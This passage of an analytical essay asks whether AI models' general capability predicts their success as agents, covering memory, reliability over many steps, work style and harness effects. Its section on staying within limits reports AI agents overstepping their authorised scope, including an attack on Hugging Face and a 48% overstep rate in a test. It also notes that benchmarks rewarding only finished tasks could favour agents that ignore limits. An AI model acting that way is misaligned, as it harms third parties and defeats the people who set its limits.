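The best reply to this is that the same trait might explain both why some people are more able than others and how one person improves. Taller people can reach higher shelves, and a child can reach higher shelves as they grow. Comparing people of different heights therefore predicts what happens when one person grows, because height extends reach in both cases. If general capability works like height, we can predict the effect of improving a model by comparing models.

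This reply has some philosophical support. Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a factor such as g is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each person. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, responded that this shows what strong assumptions such models need. People who believe that g causes good performance, as premise 2 more or less requires, must also think that raising someone's g would improve that person's work. But this follows from their belief and isn't evidence for it. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, treat the gap between within-person and between-person findings as a division running through all of psychology.

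Raising an adult's g to measure the effect on job performance is very hard, but developers can run the equivalent experiment on a model. They could give copies of one model different amounts of extra general training, with no agentic examples, then give every copy identical agentic training and test it in the same harness. Models one unit apart in capability might usually differ by 10 points in agentic success. If general capability causes that difference, the extra training should also add about 10 points per unit. A gain of 4 points per unit would mean that most of the difference between models came from other things their developers had done.

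Researchers could run the test in reverse by compressing a model until its general scores fall, then checking whether its agentic success falls by the expected amount. This version would be less convincing on its own, because compression might damage agentic skills separately from general ability. The closest existing evidence is Qin and colleagues' comparison of four Qwen3 models. The larger models generally did better, which is consistent with a shared cause, but the models only answered questions about agentic work.

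## What do human workers share that AI agents may lack?

Nearly all human workers remember what happened yesterday, learn from their work, keep to a goal and know roughly what they aren't allowed to do. AI agents do these things less dependably, though some of the gaps narrowed quickly in 2026. Unreliability on long tasks probably only delays the expected link between general capability and success as an agent. Poor learning on the job and poor respect for limits could weaken that link, because neither clearly improves as models become more capable.

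Studies of workers can't show how much these traits matter because nearly all workers have them, which is an extreme case of range restriction. For example, nearly every accountant can read, so a reading test wouldn't predict which accountants are best, even though nobody would hire one who couldn't read.

Basic abilities also tend to occur together in people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that an extreme deficit in one broad ability usually impairs a person's functioning significantly. An accountant who reasons well but forgets each day's work would therefore be very unusual, and she probably wouldn't be employed and so wouldn't appear in psychologists' studies of workers.

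If all agents equally lack a trait that human workers share, they will all do worse, but the more capable ones may still do better than the rest. Agents would then succeed, only later than the human evidence suggests. If some agents have the trait and others don't, and this has little to do with general capability, the link between capability and job performance weakens. The link strengthens if the trait improves along with capability, because more capable agents then benefit from both.

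### Memory and learning on the job

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, drew up a profile of what models lack compared with a well-educated adult. They divided human cognition into ten abilities, worth 10 points each, and adapted tests from human psychology to score two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
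| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two and a half years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. So at least between these two models, general capability improved substantially without any improvement in this trait.

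Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving each ability the same weight. A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90, even though it couldn't retain anything between sessions. He adds that many current models imitate lasting memory by using a very large context window (the text a model can take in at once) or looking things up in an external store.

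An employer may not care whether the memory is an imitation. If an agent reads its notes from Monday and does Tuesday's work better because of them, it has learned on the job in the sense that matters to the employer. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing conventions. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this should need fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

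Each system did the tasks twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting fresh every time. The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the average result with experience, *r*₀ the result without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the best possible result. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 / 60 = 25%.

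The best system was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory software, just the full history of its earlier work in the context window. It gained 25.4%. Most dedicated memory systems did worse, and the most expensive one gained only 8.6%. Some agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. It's hard to say how bad 25% is without knowing how much a person would gain from the same tasks, but it is clearly far from what is possible.

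More capable models weren't better at learning. With the full history in context, these were the gains:

| Model | Gain from experience |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% |

Anthropic and Google each have two models in the table, and in both cases the model from the more powerful line gained less. The difference between the Claude models could easily be chance, but the difference between the Gemini models is less likely to be. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is some evidence that learning on the job is a separate trait from general capability, which would weaken the link between general capability and success in long-running work.

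Newer models do better on harder material, though it is less clear that learning is the reason. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each made up of five linked assignments. In one task, an agent has to work out which bugs affect a chip, fix them, test the fixes and write to customers about them. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. Across 17 systems, that feedback and second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

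Those two figures for the best system are close to what we would see if it passed about three-quarters of the assignments it reached, whether early or late in the task. A steady rate could mean that it learned nothing, or that it learned enough to keep up as the assignments got harder. Telling these apart would require running the same agents with their memory switched off, as Asawa and colleagues did.

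### How much of this does the harness supply?

Human workers bring their own memory to a job, whereas an AI agent's memory depends largely on its harness. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal.

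In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The best score in each came at a different level of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare them row by row:

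| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Using the adapter was also usually much cheaper, presumably because Astra didn't have to work out the same things again.

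OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this kind of forgetting affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored 48%.

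OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that make its models look good, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. But with similar harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38% and Astra scored almost 100%. Although the two scores come from different sets of games, the gap is too large for the harness to account for most of Astra's result.

The results are also evidence that agents can learn from experience. With the Provider Adapter, which let it remember what it had tried, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games. However, games have fixed rules and a definite end, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and office work has neither.

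AI agents' lack of memory within a single task now looks like a temporary problem, since developers can already supply much of that memory. This lack also weakens the correlation whenever researchers compare models in harnesses that suit some models better than others. Learning over months of work is a separate problem, and there is much less evidence about it.

### Reliability over many steps

Small differences in reliability per step can matter even more over 100 steps than over 20. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the project, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing (.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. The same arithmetic applies to marking in the *Continual Learning Exam*, where an agent must meet all of about 27 criteria to pass an assignment. Meeting each one 99% of the time would give a pass rate of 76%, very close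 to the three-quarters that fits the best system's results.

Error correction breaks the assumption of independence. An agent that runs its tests at step 60 may discover a mistake from step 20 and fix it, so whether step 20 fails depends on what happens at step 60. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but corrects none does equally well.

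Dependence between steps can also make things worse. If the agent misreads its instructions at step 20 and doesn't notice, it may do the next 80 steps very well but be solving the wrong problem.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data roughly fitted the simplest possible model, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, measured in the time a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of success is

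*p*(*t*) = .5^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and to succeed 99% of the time, about one-seventieth as long.

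Humans did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that humans may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the human data mixed people of different skill. The less skilled people fail early, leaving the more skilled ones, so the risk appears to fall over time.

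### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, in which the risk can rise or fall:

*p*(*t*) = .5^((*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the risk is constant. If it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about .6 for AI agents and .37 for humans. Here is what they imply for an agent and a human with the same 50% horizon:

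| | A tenth of the horizon | The horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (*k* = .6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Humans (*k* = .37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The human would fail more of the short tasks but complete three times as many of the very long ones. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same *k*, so on this reading greater capability made agents less likely to fail but didn't make them handle long tasks more as humans do.

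These curves probably show nothing about what happens during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. If we treat the two-hour tasks as one-hour tasks that went on longer, 71% of the agents that got through the first hour appear to have got through the second as well. The second hour seems safer than the first because the easier tasks make up more of the successes, even though the risk stays constant within each task.

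Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve like METR's, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task. He proposes looking at repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk falls during a task, the one long success is more likely than the two short ones, and if the risk rises, it is less likely.

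On METR's data, the test gave no evidence of a falling risk for any model, and it suggested a rising risk for the five best models in the earlier data. The later data are less clear, because the sign of a rising risk disappears for all ten of the best models if we include only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people. The method also relies on several assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, such as that runs of the same task are independent. Even a rising risk needn't mean that errors accumulate, because a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent.

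Ord's original model is therefore still a reasonable rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's horizon, but not for estimating horizons at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

Compounding errors mostly raise the level of capability an agent needs before further gains noticeably improve its success rate. On a project with 100 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% takes an agent from almost no chance of finishing to 0.6%. A researcher who compared models in that range would conclude that capability made no difference. Raising the rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, however, increases the chance of finishing from about 37% to 90%.

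### Work style

Employers also care how people work. In people, conscientiousness predicts performance, so we might expect something similar among agents. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for such traits in agents' behaviour. They analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 records of agents at work, drawn from a set of 345,667 and covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. They adjusted for the task and the harness, then kept only behaviour that was stable for each model and differed between models.

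This left six traits. The table gives each trait's correlation with task success and with the model's release date. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Trait | What the agent does | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Says what it will do next at almost every step | .38\* | .42\* |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | .06 | −.24\* |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences | .00 | −.36\* |
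| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you" and "please" | −.31\* | −.68\* |
| Energetic | Describes its own checking, with positive remarks | −.20 | −.53\* |
| Absolutist | Uses words like "never" and "always" | −.11 | −.06 |

Planfulness is the only trait associated with greater success. The negative result for "responsible" isn't alarming, because the trait refers to friendly wording, not whether the agent acts responsibly.

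Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps agents succeed. That is plausible, but newer models are both more planful and better at most things. Suppose that success correlates .50 with release date, which is a guess. For models of the same age, the correlation between planfulness and success would then be

(.38 − .42 × .50) / √((1 − .42²)(1 − .50²)) = .22

and the one for "responsible" would be about .05, or practically nothing. Planfulness may still help, but probably less than the table suggests. If it improves with general capability, it strengthens the expected link slightly.

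Of the six, planfulness is the closest to keeping to a goal, but an agent can announce a plan at every step and still drift from what its user wanted. We can't tell from these records whether an agent would still be working on the right problem after three weeks.

Like research on workers, the study cannot detect what all its subjects have in common. Its method discards any behaviour on which models barely differ, so a bad habit shared by every model could not appear among the six traits.

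An employer also can't find out how conscientious an agent is by giving it a personality questionnaire. Models' self-reported conscientiousness correlated only .12 with how planful they were, which was not statistically significant. In people, self-reports and matching behaviour usually correlate at about .30.

### Staying within limits

Most employees understand without being told that they shouldn't break into a supplier's computer to meet a deadline. Some AI agents seem not to understand this. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

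This is a big improvement, but a developer's result on its own test is limited evidence about other situations. A score of zero also doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the test had 100 independent cases, for example, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%, and an agent that faced a thousand such situations a day could overstep about 30 times a day. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably keep to its authorised scope.

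Poor respect for limits weakens the expected link between general capability and success, if "success" means work that an employer would accept. GMA barely predicts counterproductive behaviour among people, and there is little reason to assume that general capability predicts it better among models. A more capable agent may understand its instructions better, but it can also find more ways around them. If a benchmark rewards only finished tasks, an agent that ignores limits may even score higher than one that stops and reports that the task is impossible.

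### Where agents have the advantage

Agents also have advantages that no worker has, most obviously breadth of knowledge. Few people know both law and chemistry well. Hunter argues that ability helps workers mainly by helping them acquire job knowledge. A model has much of that knowledge before it starts, which makes all models more successful. This probably also weakens the link between ability and performance a little in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, because models that all know the material differ little in how well they know it. The advantage doesn't extend to knowledge that exists only inside one company.

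Speed is a mixed advantage for AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 3 points out of 10 for it, because their measure includes reaction times and moving a pointer as well as reading and writing. But language models produce text much faster than people, so an agent can check its work several times and still finish first. This should strengthen the link between general intelligence and job performance if better models also make better use of the extra time. Time horizons don't measure an agent's speed, because they count only the time humans take.

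A company can also run many copies of an agent on the same task and keep the best result. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of success, ten copies will produce at least one success 97% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran a model several times on a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In the extreme case, where a model always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, ten copies are no better than one. Running copies also helps only if someone can tell which result is right, which is easy for a program that has to pass a test but hard for a business strategy.

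Where copies do help, their effect on the link depends on how difficult the task is. If one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%, both will almost always succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, so capability matters less. On a harder task, where the two models succeed 5% and 1% of the time, ten attempts raise their chances of at least one success to about 40% and 10%, so the gap between them grows.

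The most important advantage may be that developers can fix a missing trait. An employer who discovers that a worker can't remember instructions has few options, but OpenAI tripled a model's score by changing two settings, and every copy of the model can use them. While only some developers have made such a fix, the link between general capability and job performance is weaker, because agents then differ for reasons unrelated to general capability. Once every developer has made it, the trait no longer distinguishes one agent from another, just as the ability to read doesn't distinguish one accountant from another, and the link should recover. Developers still have to test each new model for the trait because a new model, unlike a new employee, may lack something that all its predecessors had.
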